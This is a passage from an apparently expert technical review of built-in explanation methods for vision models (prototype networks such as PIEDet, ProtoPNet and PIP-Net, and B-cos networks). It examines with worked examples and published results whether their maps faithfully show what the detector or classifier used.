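The loss that makes the prototypes perpendicular is another reason to doubt that they represent typical patterns. Buses and cars share wheels, windows and headlights, so their typical features should be similar. Forcing the two prototypes apart probably helps the detector distinguish the classes, but each prototype then represents what distinguishes its class rather than what members of the class look like. PIEDet also doesn't link its prototypes to training patches, so a user can't look at a patch to see what a prototype represents.

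### One map for three scales and every person

A one-stage detector takes the class score of a detection from one position on one scale. If the left person's detection comes from a position near the chest on the coarsest scale, the responses at the head and feet do not contribute to its score. They belong to other candidate boxes, which non-maximum suppression later removes. Only one value across the three response maps therefore contributes to the detection's score, and equation 5 averages it with two values that do not.

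Averaging across scales can put the brightest spot in the wrong place. Suppose the response at the left person's chest is 0.9 on the coarsest scale and 0.05 on the other two, while a patch of pavement gets 0.4 on all three. The pavement is brighter on the map because its average is 0.40 and the chest's is 0.33, yet the pavement produces no detection at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

PIEDet's training makes such disagreement between scales normal. With the published settings, the finest scale learns from objects up to 32 pixels wide and tall, the middle scale from objects up to 128 pixels, and the coarsest from objects up to the height of the image. The left person's box is 100 by 200 pixels, so it is labelled as a person only at the coarsest scale. At the other two, the matching loss treats the same region as background. A more distant person of 70 by 120 pixels is labelled as a person at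 two scales. If the responses followed these labels exactly, they would average 1/3 for the left person and 2/3 for the distant one, and the distant person would appear twice as bright after stretching. This difference would reflect only the two people's sizes, not the detector's confidence in either.

Stretching gives every map a brightest spot with a value of 1, even if the highest average response for that class was 0.02. A map for "dog" on a photograph without dogs would therefore look as definite as the map for "person".

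PIEDet also produces just one map per class. For the photograph of two people, both appear on the same "person" map, so the left person's detection has no separate explanation. The boxes have no built-in explanation, because the branch that computes them does not use the prototypes.

In the examples that Xiang and colleagues show, the maps cover the objects more evenly than Grad-CAM or D-RISE maps and contain little background. They score about as well as ODAM's maps on insertion and deletion. Xiang and colleagues take the even coverage as confirmation that the matching loss works, and it probably is. The loss uses a version of each prototype with any overlap with the others removed. If the prototypes are already perpendicular and of length 1, this version equals the original. The loss then acts on the same response that the map displays, apart from the constant *b*, and so trains the map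 to fill annotated boxes.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging explanations against human annotations is stronger when the annotations have shaped the explanation itself. A map that fills the left person's box shows that many positions there would score highly for "person", but it doesn't show that the detection used the legs or that the pavement played no part. The features at the chest have a wide receptive field, so they may contain information about either.

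Xiang and colleagues compare PIEDet's maps only with those of post-hoc methods. A useful control would average the class scores of a normally trained YOLOv8 over the three scales and display the result beside PIEDet's map. A stricter explanation of the left person's detection would skip the averaging and give the one response that the detector used, with its scale and position. But that response is the detection's class score, which the detector already reports.

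## Do pictures of prototypes show what the network responded to?

ProtoPNet's users mostly look at pictures rather than the similarity scores it computes. For each prototype, they see a crop from a training photograph next to a crop from the new one. The score doesn't guarantee the resemblance they would naturally infer, such as between two birds' heads, because the network may have responded to more than the cropped area, or to something in it that people can't see. The experiments on this question used image classifiers, mostly of birds and cars, and only some of the results should apply to detectors.

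### From 49 numbers to a crop

ProtoPNet turns the similarities between a prototype and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a crop as follows:

1. Take the similarity at each position of the 7 by 7 feature grid.
2. Enlarge this small map to the size of the photograph with cubic interpolation, which fills the gaps between the 49 values with a smooth surface.
3. Find the highest 5% of the enlarged values and draw the smallest box that contains them.
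4. Crop the photograph to that box.

The top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so a single compact peak gives a crop about 50 pixels wide. If the map has two distant peaks of similar height, the box must include both and may cover most of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues also object that the smooth map makes 49 numbers look like a measurement for every pixel.

Many later classifiers use the same procedure or a close variant. ProtoTree, which compares a photograph with prototypes at the branches of a decision tree, keeps only the highest similarity and sets the rest to zero before enlarging the map. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that enlarging the map relies on the assumption that the network preserves spatial information, so that each position in the grid corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph.

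*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) shows with a tiny example that this assumption can fail. The example network has two layers that each shift the image towards the bottom right, and the second also lowers the resolution. If only the top left pixel of a 3 by 3 image is bright, the 2 by 2 output is bright only at the bottom right. When that output is enlarged to the size of the image, it highlights the bottom right corner, which contributed nothing. Trained networks are unlikely to shift everything in one direction, so the example shows only that positions in the output aren't guaranteed to match positions in the image.

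### What one grid position depends on

Even if the crop is in the right place, it may be much too small. The receptive field of a grid position grows with every layer, according to two rules:

new receptive field = old receptive field + (filter width − 1) × old spacing

new spacing = old spacing × stride.

The spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring grid positions, and the stride is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Take a simple backbone with five blocks. Each block has a layer of 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1, followed by another with a stride of 2. In the first block, the receptive field grows from 1 pixel to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and then to 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the spacing doubles to 2. The remaining blocks follow the same rules:

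| After block | Spacing (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 29 |
| 4 | 16 | 61 |
| 5 | 32 | 125 |

A spacing of 32 pixels gives a 7 by 7 grid on a photograph 224 pixels wide. The central position depends on a square 125 pixels wide, which covers 31% of the photograph. A crop 50 pixels wide covers 5%, so it leaves out more than four fifths of the pixels that could have influenced the similarity. Each further layer with a stride of 1 would widen the square by 2 × 32 = 64 pixels, so after two more it would be 253 pixels wide, larger than the photograph.

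Real backbones have many more layers than this. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives the receptive field of ResNet-50, a common backbone, as 427 by 427 pixels. Carmichael and colleagues found that in most of the backbones used by earlier prototype classifiers, every grid position depends on every pixel of the photograph. The lowest figure was for VGG19, where a grid position depends on 70% of the pixels on average. They conclude that in most cases these classifiers compare a prototype with the entire image, not just the part shown in the crop.

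However, a receptive field shows only which pixels can affect a score, not how much each one does. The pixels in the crop might still account for nearly all of the similarity. Testing this requires an experiment.

### Enlargement against other ways of finding the pixels

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran a deletion test on the similarity score. They found the grid position that best matched a prototype, removed the pixels that a map ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity remained there. They removed at most 2% of the pixels because a network may behave unpredictably on images with larger gaps.

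They compared three maps: the usual enlargement of the grid, SmoothGrad multiplied by the pixel values, and Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). PRP passes the similarity score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. SmoothGrad and PRP use the network's weights, whereas enlargement ignores the layers between the photograph and the grid.

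This table gives the average share of the similarity that remained during the test, calculated from the reported areas under the curves. Lower is better. The figures are for patches of test photographs, and the bird photographs used for ProtoPNet were cropped to the bird beforehand.

| Classifier and backbone | Images | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Cropped birds | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
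| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

Enlargement was the worst method in every row. With ProtoTree on birds, removing the pixels it ranked highest left 95% of the similarity, so those pixels can't have been the main reason for the match. The methods differed least on cropped birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because the bird fills so much of a cropped photograph that even a random guess would often hit important pixels.

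They then counted how many patches lay almost entirely on the background. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's bird prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs did. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%, which amounted to only one of the prototypes. A user who trusted the crops would have concluded that the classifier often recognised birds by branches and sky. As with the pointing game, overlap with the bird doesn't establish that a map is faithful, but PRP also did much better in the deletion test, so the crops probably made a reasonable classifier look biased. Pictures can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's pictures hid a classifier's reliance on an artefact such as a watermark.

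They continued deleting pixels in PRP's order, up to 10% of the image. With ResNet-50, the similarity to ProtoPNet's prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels had been deleted. With ProtoTree, this took about 7%. They treat these figures as estimates of the area the network effectively used, which would be far smaller than the full receptive field. But the deleted pixels need not form one compact patch, and the result shows only that they were necessary for the match, not that they were sufficient.

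Wolf and colleagues also found that enlargement ranks pixels badly, but they disagree about the area. They estimated each pixel's Shapley value for the distance between a prototype and the photograph. To compare the methods, they took the training photograph each prototype came from, where the distance is zero, and measured how much the distance grew when they removed the highest-ranked pixels. On birds, the average change was 0.0004 with enlargement and 3.7 with Shapley values, so removing the pixels marked by enlargement hardly changed the distance. That matters more than the ratio between the two figures, which they stress is over a thousand, because any ratio to a number so close to zero will be huge.

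The Shapley maps covered most of the photograph, including much of the background, so Wolf and colleagues concluded that a prototype can't be shown as a crop. Their maps and PRP's could both be roughly right if a few pixels have most of the influence and the rest have a little each. Wolf and colleagues admit their maps are harder to interpret. They also changed the classifier slightly by removing the logarithm from the similarity formula.

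SmoothGrad, PRP and Shapley values are post-hoc methods. The similarity score is built into the network, but the picture is only as reliable as the method that produced it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* chose PRP because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison, but PRP has not done well on every network.

### Smaller receptive fields

Another remedy is to change the network so that a crop can be both small and complete. Carmichael and colleagues' classifier, PixPNet, takes its features from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. It also assigns each position's similarity to every pixel in that position's receptive field, instead of enlarging the similarity map, and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. The box for the best-matching position is then its exact receptive field, so no pixel outside the box can have affected the score.

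To test the maps, Carmichael and colleagues started from an image of random pixels and restored the real ones in order of importance until the similarity returned to its original level. These are the shares of pixels they had to restore for backbones cut off at different layers (lower is better).

| Backbone | Average receptive field | PixPNet's map | Enlargement | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.4% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
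| VGG16 | 52.5% | 32.0% | 55.5% | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100% |

PRP was far better than enlargement on ResNet-18 but slightly worse on ResNet-50, so it isn't a safe replacement for every backbone. PixPNet's map did best each time, but it had an advantage, because restoring a position's entire receptive field must restore its similarity, however the pixels inside are ranked. The map doesn't distinguish between pixels that lie in exactly the same receptive fields. Carmichael and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a finer division within a field. That seems too strict, since deletion tests can compare two ways of ranking the pixels even if they can't prove that either is right.

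Small receptive fields cost some accuracy. These results are for PixPNet on uncropped photographs of birds from the CUB dataset:

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG13, cut later | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG19 | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG19, cut later | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

The fairest comparisons are between two versions of the same backbone, where the version with the smaller field scores about 3 points lower. Even these don't isolate the effect of the field, because that version also has fewer layers. The smallest field covers 9.7% of the photograph, which is a square about 70 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and could show a head or a wing. The guarantee still holds for a field covering 70% of the photograph, but a region that large doesn't identify a part.

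Comparisons with older classifiers are less reliable. ProtoPNet's published accuracy is 80.2% on cropped bird photographs, but Carmichael and colleagues found that its code used the test photographs to guide training. They report that none of the later versions with public code kept a separate validation set either. The published figures may be somewhat too high, which would make PixPNet's loss of accuracy look larger than it is.

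*This actually looks like that* limits the receptive field in another way, by replacing the usual backbone with BagNet, a network designed to have small, fixed-size receptive fields. Both methods can guarantee that the evidence for a match lies within a particular area, but they don't show what in that area the network responded to.

### Similar to the network but not to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a prototype explanation makes sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions on ProtoPNet.

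In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, which made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. The classifier still gave the right species. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved to the chosen place. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with ResNet-34. These rates would be lower with only one prototype per photograph. They also don't show how often ordinary photographs produce such matches, because the noise was designed to cause them. Training the classifier on images with similar noise reduced the rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

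The other experiment is more realistic. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, chosen at random, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. This could happen by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources. Here is the accuracy on test photographs with the same compression pattern and on the original, uncompressed ones:

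| Backbone | Same compression pattern | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The classifier had learned to use the compression, which narrows 200 possible species down to 100. When Hoffmann and colleagues showed it a photograph without compression, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply in their examples, and other prototypes often became the best match. The crops didn't show this, so a user would see two similar birds' heads and assume that their shape or colour explained the match. Better localisation wouldn't help, because the traces of compression are on the head too.

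The remedy was to compress each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then between 76.3% and 77.7%, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for the ProtoPNets trained without any compression. Only ResNet-34 lost more than a tenth of a point, although Hoffmann and colleagues describe their countermeasures as reducing accuracy. The similarities became more stable, though not completely. But this remedy helps only if the developer already suspects compression.

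Accuracy doesn't show whether the pictures make sense either. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that a bird classifier whose explanations used prototypes from car images was still about 85% accurate.

### Training prototypes to be visually consistent

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, attributes part of the mismatch to how earlier classifiers learn prototypes. These classifiers are trained on the assumption that images of the same class share the same prototypes. If each picture in a class shows either a sun or a dog, the network can meet its training objective by learning one prototype that responds to both, although the two look nothing alike.

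PIP-Net is an image classifier that first learns its prototypes without any labels. At each grid position, the activations of all prototypes add up to 1. During training, the network sees two altered versions of the same photograph, and a loss encourages it to assign each patch to the same prototype in both:

loss = average over positions of −log(inner product of the two lists of activations).

Suppose there are two prototypes, and their activations for a patch are 0.9 and 0.1 in both versions. The inner product is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the activations in the second version are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the inner product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. The network could reduce this loss to zero by using one prototype for everything, so training adds a second loss that is lower when the network uses every prototype at least once in each batch of images.

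Nauta and colleagues measured the purity of each prototype, which is how often 32-by-32-pixel patches from the ten photographs that best matched it contained the same annotated part of the bird. Average purity on test photographs was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.65 for PIP-Net, both with ResNet backbones. PIP-Net with a newer backbone, ConvNeXt, reached 0.93, so the backbone mattered at least as much as the new training.

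PIP-Net is not clearly less accurate than other prototype classifiers. On birds it reached 84.3% with ConvNeXt and 82.0% with ResNet-50, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 85.5% for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. It is less accurate than an ordinary network. On PartImageNet, a dataset of 158 varied classes, PIP-Net scored 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%, though Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for this dataset.

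PIP-Net still assumes that the feature grid preserves positions. A purity of 0.93 is fairly good evidence that this is roughly true of this network, because misplaced patches would rarely keep showing the same part. But purity doesn't show that the patch alone caused the activation. The network could recognise the bird first and then activate a "beak" prototype where the beak should be, as with concept bottleneck models trained on species-wide labels. The network also learns to ignore only the kinds of alteration used in training, so it might still rely on a shortcut such as compression.

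### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Several newer classifiers fix other faults but keep the old way of finding the part of the image that a prototype responded to. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) deals with prototypes that respond to two different-looking sets of patches. It duplicates such a prototype and its weights, then trains the two copies so that each responds to one set, while the rest of the network stays frozen to protect its accuracy.

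*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep several prototypes of a class from highlighting the same part. Its method groups the features of each class into clusters of roughly equal size and uses the average of each cluster as a prototype. The paper measures distinctiveness as 100% minus the average IoU between boxes drawn around the prototypes' peaks. With five prototypes per class and the same vision transformer backbone (DINOv2 ViT-B), the method scored 94.5% and ProtoPNet scored 12.0%. The method also classified birds more accurately, at 90.8% compared with 88.2%.

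The repair therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the score relies on enlarged maps with a fixed-size box around each peak. Because a vision transformer mixes information between patches, two separate boxes could mark positions that store the same evidence, gathered from the whole photograph.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still states that the grid position with the highest similarity "precisely localizes the semantic part in the input". *ProtoQuant* (2026) is more cautious. On a benchmark for spatial misalignment, its change in prototype activation was 0.07 with a transformer backbone and 6.80 with a convolutional one, but prototype locations changed about as much as in earlier classifiers. *ProtoQuant* attributes the changes in location to inaccurate methods of visualising prototypes. If that is correct, pictures of prototypes can still be inaccurate even when the prototypes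 are more stable.

### Which results should carry over to detectors?

The receptive-field calculation applies directly to detectors, because they use the same kinds of backbone. ProtoP-OD, for example, computes its prototype activations from ResNet features. With a field 427 pixels wide, the features at the left person's head can depend on that person's whole 100-by-200-pixel box and on the second person. Detectors often work on larger photographs than classifiers, so the field may cover a smaller share of the image, but it is still far larger than a head. A bright spot on PIEDet's enlarged map likewise marks a grid position, not the pixels that produced the response.

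The compression result should carry over to detectors, but more weakly. Learning to draw boxes doesn't make a detector's measure of similarity match people's, and a detector could learn a similar shortcut from a dataset in which most images of one class came from one camera. But compression affects the whole photograph, so it doesn't indicate where the object is. Many photographs also contain several classes, which makes compression a weaker clue to any one of them.

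ProtoTree's high share of background crops is less likely to recur in a detector. A classifier's loss doesn't increase when a bird's features end up at the wrong grid position, as long as the label is right. A detector also has to predict a box, so its training discourages features that don't preserve position. The box-based losses of ProtoP-OD and PIEDet should have the same effect. An active "person" prototype at the left person's elbow is therefore probably in roughly the right place, even if the features there depend on the face or the pavement.

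Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion test could check this. It would be simpler than a deletion test on a whole detection, because the tester would follow one prototype's activation at one grid position and wouldn't have to match a new list of boxes with the old one. If covering the left person's face greatly reduced the activation at the elbow, while covering a similar area of pavement did not, much of the elbow's brightness on the map would be due to the face.

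## Can a network be built so that pixel contributions add up exactly to its output?

Drawing a picture of a prototype requires tracing a score at one grid position back to pixels, and different methods for doing this give different results. B-cos networks build the tracing into the architecture, so that for any image, the network's score for a class equals a sum with one term per pixel. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the design for image classifiers, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to more kinds of network. Nearly all the evidence about B-cos networks still comes from classifiers.

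### A unit that rewards alignment

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. This sum equals ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos(*x*, *w*), where ‖*w*‖ and ‖*x*‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. The unit can therefore give a large output because the weights match the input, or just because the weights are large. A B-cos unit rescales its weights to length 1, written *ŵ*, and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

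B-cos(*x*; *w*) = ⟨*ŵ*, *x*⟩ · |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|ᴮ⁻¹.

The designer chooses B. At B = 1, the extra factor disappears, and a unit with a cosine of 0.5 gives half its maximum output. At B = 2, the same unit gives a quarter. The maximum is ‖*x*‖, which the unit reaches only when its weights and input point in the same direction.

The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and falls as the score of the correct class rises. Since no unit can exceed its limit, the network raises that score by aligning its weights with patterns that occur in images of the class. A higher B makes this alignment matter more for the score. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the maps located the right object much better.

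### How the layers collapse into one matrix

Once the image is fixed, every cosine factor is just a number. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, whose rows are the weight vectors scaled by their cosine factors. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix *W*(*x*):

output = *W*(*x*) *x*.

The row of *W*(*x*) for a class has one weight for each colour channel of each pixel. A pixel's contribution is the sum of its channel values, each multiplied by its weight.

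This example uses a tiny network with B = 2 and invented values for three pixels: 2.4 for the left person's head, 0.7 for the torso and 1.2 for the pavement.

1. Unit 1 sees the head and the torso and has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.0. The length of its input is 2.5, so the cosine is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8 and the output is 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6.
2. Unit 2 sees only the pavement, with a weight of 1, and passes on 1.2.
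3. The "person" unit gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of 0. The weighted sum is 1.6, the length of its input is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2.0, and the cosine is 0.8. The class score is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28.

Multiplying the weights and cosine factors along each path gives *W*(*x*) = (0.384, 0.512, 0). The head contributes 0.384 × 2.4 = 0.92, the torso 0.512 × 0.7 = 0.36 and the pavement 0, which add up to 1.28.

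Ordinary ReLU networks collapse in almost the same way, but their layers also add constants called biases, which belong to no pixel. In some small networks that Böhle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with biases in the normalisation layers, the biases accounted for most of the difference in score between the two highest-scoring classes. The researchers therefore removed all biases from their convolutional networks. Their vision transformers still add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, so the pixel contributions in those networks don't add up to the full score.

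The pixel contributions add up to the raw class score, not the confidence. To get the confidence, the network rescales this sum, adds a fixed constant and applies the sigmoid.

### The grid test

Both papers measure the quality of the maps with a grid test:

1. Choose photographs that the classifier labels correctly and with high confidence.
2. Tile nine of them, all of different classes, into a 3 by 3 grid.
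3. For each class in the grid, compute the map for its score and measure what share of the positive contributions falls on the right tile.

A map that spread its credit evenly would score 11%. The right answer is clearer than in the pointing game, where a map for a surfboard loses points for marking the sea even if the network used the sea. In the grid, the sea is on the same tile as the surfboard, so marking it doesn't lower the score. The other eight tiles show unrelated classes and should rarely be evidence for a surfboard.

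A network may occasionally detect something like a surfboard in another tile, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that the test penalises a map for showing this faithfully. The test also relies on the network treating each tile much as it treats a whole photograph. This is doubtful for transformers, which exchange information across the entire image, so Böhle and colleagues applied transformers to one window at a time on 2 by 2 grids. Finally, a map that filled the right tile evenly would score 100% without showing which pixels mattered.

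These are their 2023 results for classifiers trained on ImageNet, with Integrated Gradients as the post-hoc method for comparison.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Grid score, built-in map | Grid score, Integrated Gradients on the B-cos network | Grid score, Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
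| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 63.0% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

The first three networks lost little accuracy, but ConvNeXt-Tiny, the newest, lost 5 points. Böhle and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a training recipe that other researchers had tuned for the ordinary ConvNeXt. Small transformers lost up to 10 points and large ones less than 1.

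In their 2022 networks, Böhle and colleagues replaced each ordinary unit with two B-cos units and kept the larger of the two outputs, which doubled the weights in DenseNet-121 from 7.9 to 15.8 million. After longer training, this version matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 74.4%, but a B-cos version of about the ordinary size reached only 73.2%. The networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

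Integrated Gradients is a weak baseline in this test. Grad-CAM and LIME often scored well on the grids too, though in 2022 their scores varied widely from one grid to the next. Grad-CAM also explains only the last part of the network and gives a much coarser map. Still, the built-in maps scored higher than every post-hoc method, whether it was applied to the B-cos network or its ordinary counterpart. Comparing methods on the same network is fairer, because otherwise the score depends on the network as well as the method.

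Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so in *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted pretrained classifiers instead. For a given input, an ordinary network is already equivalent to a matrix plus biases, so fine-tuning only has to adapt it to the B-cos changes. They report that the converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, and needed only a fraction of the training.

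### Exact sums and the claim "faithful by design"

Arya and colleagues describe B-cos explanations as "faithful by design". The sum is exact, but that can't explain the high grid scores, because a network with B = 1 and no biases has an equally exact sum, and on CIFAR-10 its maps located objects much less well than those of networks with a higher B. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, similarly notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in the same way, but their weights at a given input don't generally align with that input.

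A bigger problem is that *W*(*x*) depends on the image, so removing one pixel can change the weights of the others. In the tiny network, the pavement contributes 0, but setting it to 0 raises the last cosine from 0.8 to 1 and the class score from 1.28 to 1.6. The pavement had been lowering the score by changing the other pixels' weights, which the map doesn't show. Similarly, subtracting the head's contribution of 0.92 from the original score gives 0.36, but removing the head from the image gives 0.16, because the torso's weight changes too. The part scores of a deformable part model have the same limitation, since covering one part makes its filter move elsewhere.

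An exact sum isn't even unique. If all three pixel values in the tiny network double, so does the class score. For any smooth function with this property, multiplying each input by the function's gradient gives contributions that also add up exactly to the output. The two maps look quite different:

| Pixel | Contribution from *W*(*x*) | Gradient times pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.92 | 0.90 |
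| Torso | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Pavement | 0 | −0.46 |
| Total | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The second map shows that the pavement counts against "person", and the first doesn't. The first correctly shows the weights that the network applied to this image, while the second correctly shows how the score responds to small changes. A user who is told only that the contributions add up can't tell which of these the map shows.

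Böhle and colleagues argue that *W*(*x*) isn't arbitrary even though it depends on the image, because it combines the learned weights that best align with the image and is the matrix the network actually applies. This argument has some merit, because if a unit's weights match its input perfectly, the cosine factor is 1 and the unit uses its learned weights unchanged. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that for large B, any sizeable output means a cosine close to 1. At B = 2, however, a cosine of 0.7 still gives 49% of the maximum output, so the cosine factors can vary considerably with the image even when the response is strong.

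The claim is therefore justified if "faithful" means only that the map shows the linear calculation the network applied to this image. The map doesn't explain how the image determined that calculation. A deletion test checks whether the map predicts what would happen if a region were removed, and an exact sum doesn't guarantee a good result on that test.

A faithful map in the first sense can also be hard to use. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks collected large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the photograph, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted those edges, but users could learn very little about the object from them. Changing the training targets fixed this. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), the maps had a grid pattern because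 some layers skip positions when they reduce the resolution. The pattern was present in *W*(*x*) itself, so the remedy was again to change the network rather than the map.

Two other follow-ups use the exact sum inside larger explanations of classifiers. *FaCT* (2025) splits the class score among learned concepts in the middle of the network and traces each concept back to pixels. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) matches features of a new photograph with features of training photographs, much as ProtoPNet does, and uses B-cos maps to show where each feature came from. It chooses the label by majority vote among the matches, so the exact sum explains each feature but not the vote.

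### Adding up small patches instead

Bag-of-local-features networks, or BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, produce an additive score more simply. The network scores each small patch of the image separately for each class, and the class score is the sum or average of the patch scores. Suppose the patches on the head, torso and pavement score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for "person", for a total of 1.4. If the patches don't overlap, covering the pavement can change only the 0.1, by an amount that depends on the fill, whereas in a B-cos network it could change every contribution.

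A BagNet doesn't explain how the pixels within a patch produce its score, because an ordinary deep network computes that score. It also can't add to the total score for a head being above a pair of legs unless a single patch contains both. B-cos networks can combine distant regions and divide the score among single pixels, but they lose the independence that makes a BagNet's patch scores easy to interpret.

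### What a detector would need

The only B-cos detector seems to be a student project at KTH in Stockholm. In *Interpreting Object Detection using B-cos*, an undated course report, Bravo and Alcibar-Zubillaga replaced the convolutional layers of the first version of YOLO with B-cos layers and trained the network on photographs of fruit. They show maps for one banana and one orange. They call the detector's performance competitive on the project's web page, but give no mAP figure there or in the report. They didn't test the maps for faithfulness or explain the edges of any box. The report also doesn't mention replacing YOLO's two fully connected layers or removing their biases, so it isn't clear that the contributions add up to the detector's output.

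The class score should be easy to split into pixel contributions. In a one-stage detector, the score at each grid position would have its own row in *W*(*x*). The map for the left person would be computed from the position that produced the detection, so it wouldn't simply merge the two people, as PIEDet's map does. It could still attribute some of the score to the second person if that position's receptive field included them. A detector that multiplies the class score by an objectness score would need two maps, because the product of two sums is not a sum with one term per pixel.

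The box is harder to split into exact pixel contributions. Suppose an anchor in an anchor-based detector like Faster R-CNN is centred at 300 pixels and is 80 pixels wide, and the network outputs *t*₁ = 0.05 and *t*₂ = 0.22. The centre of the box is 300 + 80 × 0.05 = 304. Pixel contributions can explain the shift of 4 pixels, but the other 300 come from the anchor. The width is 80 × exp(0.22), or about 100 pixels. If the left arm and the right arm each contribute 0.11 to *t*₂, the first to be counted widens the box by 9.3 pixels and the second by 10.4, so a contribution to *t*₂ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of pixels. The left edge depends on both outputs, and pixel contributions don't add up exactly to its position unless the designer makes the network predict edges directly.

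Even then, the maps for the edges might be hard to read. The argument for alignment depends on a loss that rewards high scores for the correct class. A box loss instead rewards a particular value, such as *t*₁ = 0.05, and a larger output would be a mistake. There is therefore no comparable reason to expect the weights behind that output to resemble the left person's arm or shoes. The contributions would still add up exactly, but *W*(*x*) for an edge might look no more meaningful than in an ordinary network.

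DETR starts from learned object queries, which don't come from the image, so the pixel contributions would omit their effect on the output, just as they omit the effect of the position vectors in a B-cos transformer. In a two-stage detector, the contributions would add up to the second stage's output for a given region, but they wouldn't show why the first stage proposed that region.

Non-maximum suppression isn't part of the sum because it compares finished boxes, but its decision could still be partly explained. For ambiguous photographs, Böhle and colleagues subtract one class's contribution map from another's to show what separated the two scores. Doing the same with two candidate boxes for the left person would show which pixels gave the surviving box its higher score. It wouldn't explain why the boxes overlapped enough for one to be removed, since the overlap depends on all eight of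 their edges.

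## Do built-in explanations beat post-hoc ones in the same tests?

The student project on B-cos detectors includes no faithfulness test. Xiang and colleagues did test PIEDet, the one-stage detector with one prototype per class and scale, by comparing its maps with those of five post-hoc methods. PIEDet scored better than four of them in most comparisons, but the fifth, ODAM, which multiplies a network's activations by their gradients, usually scored better than PIEDet.

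### PIEDet and ODAM on three datasets

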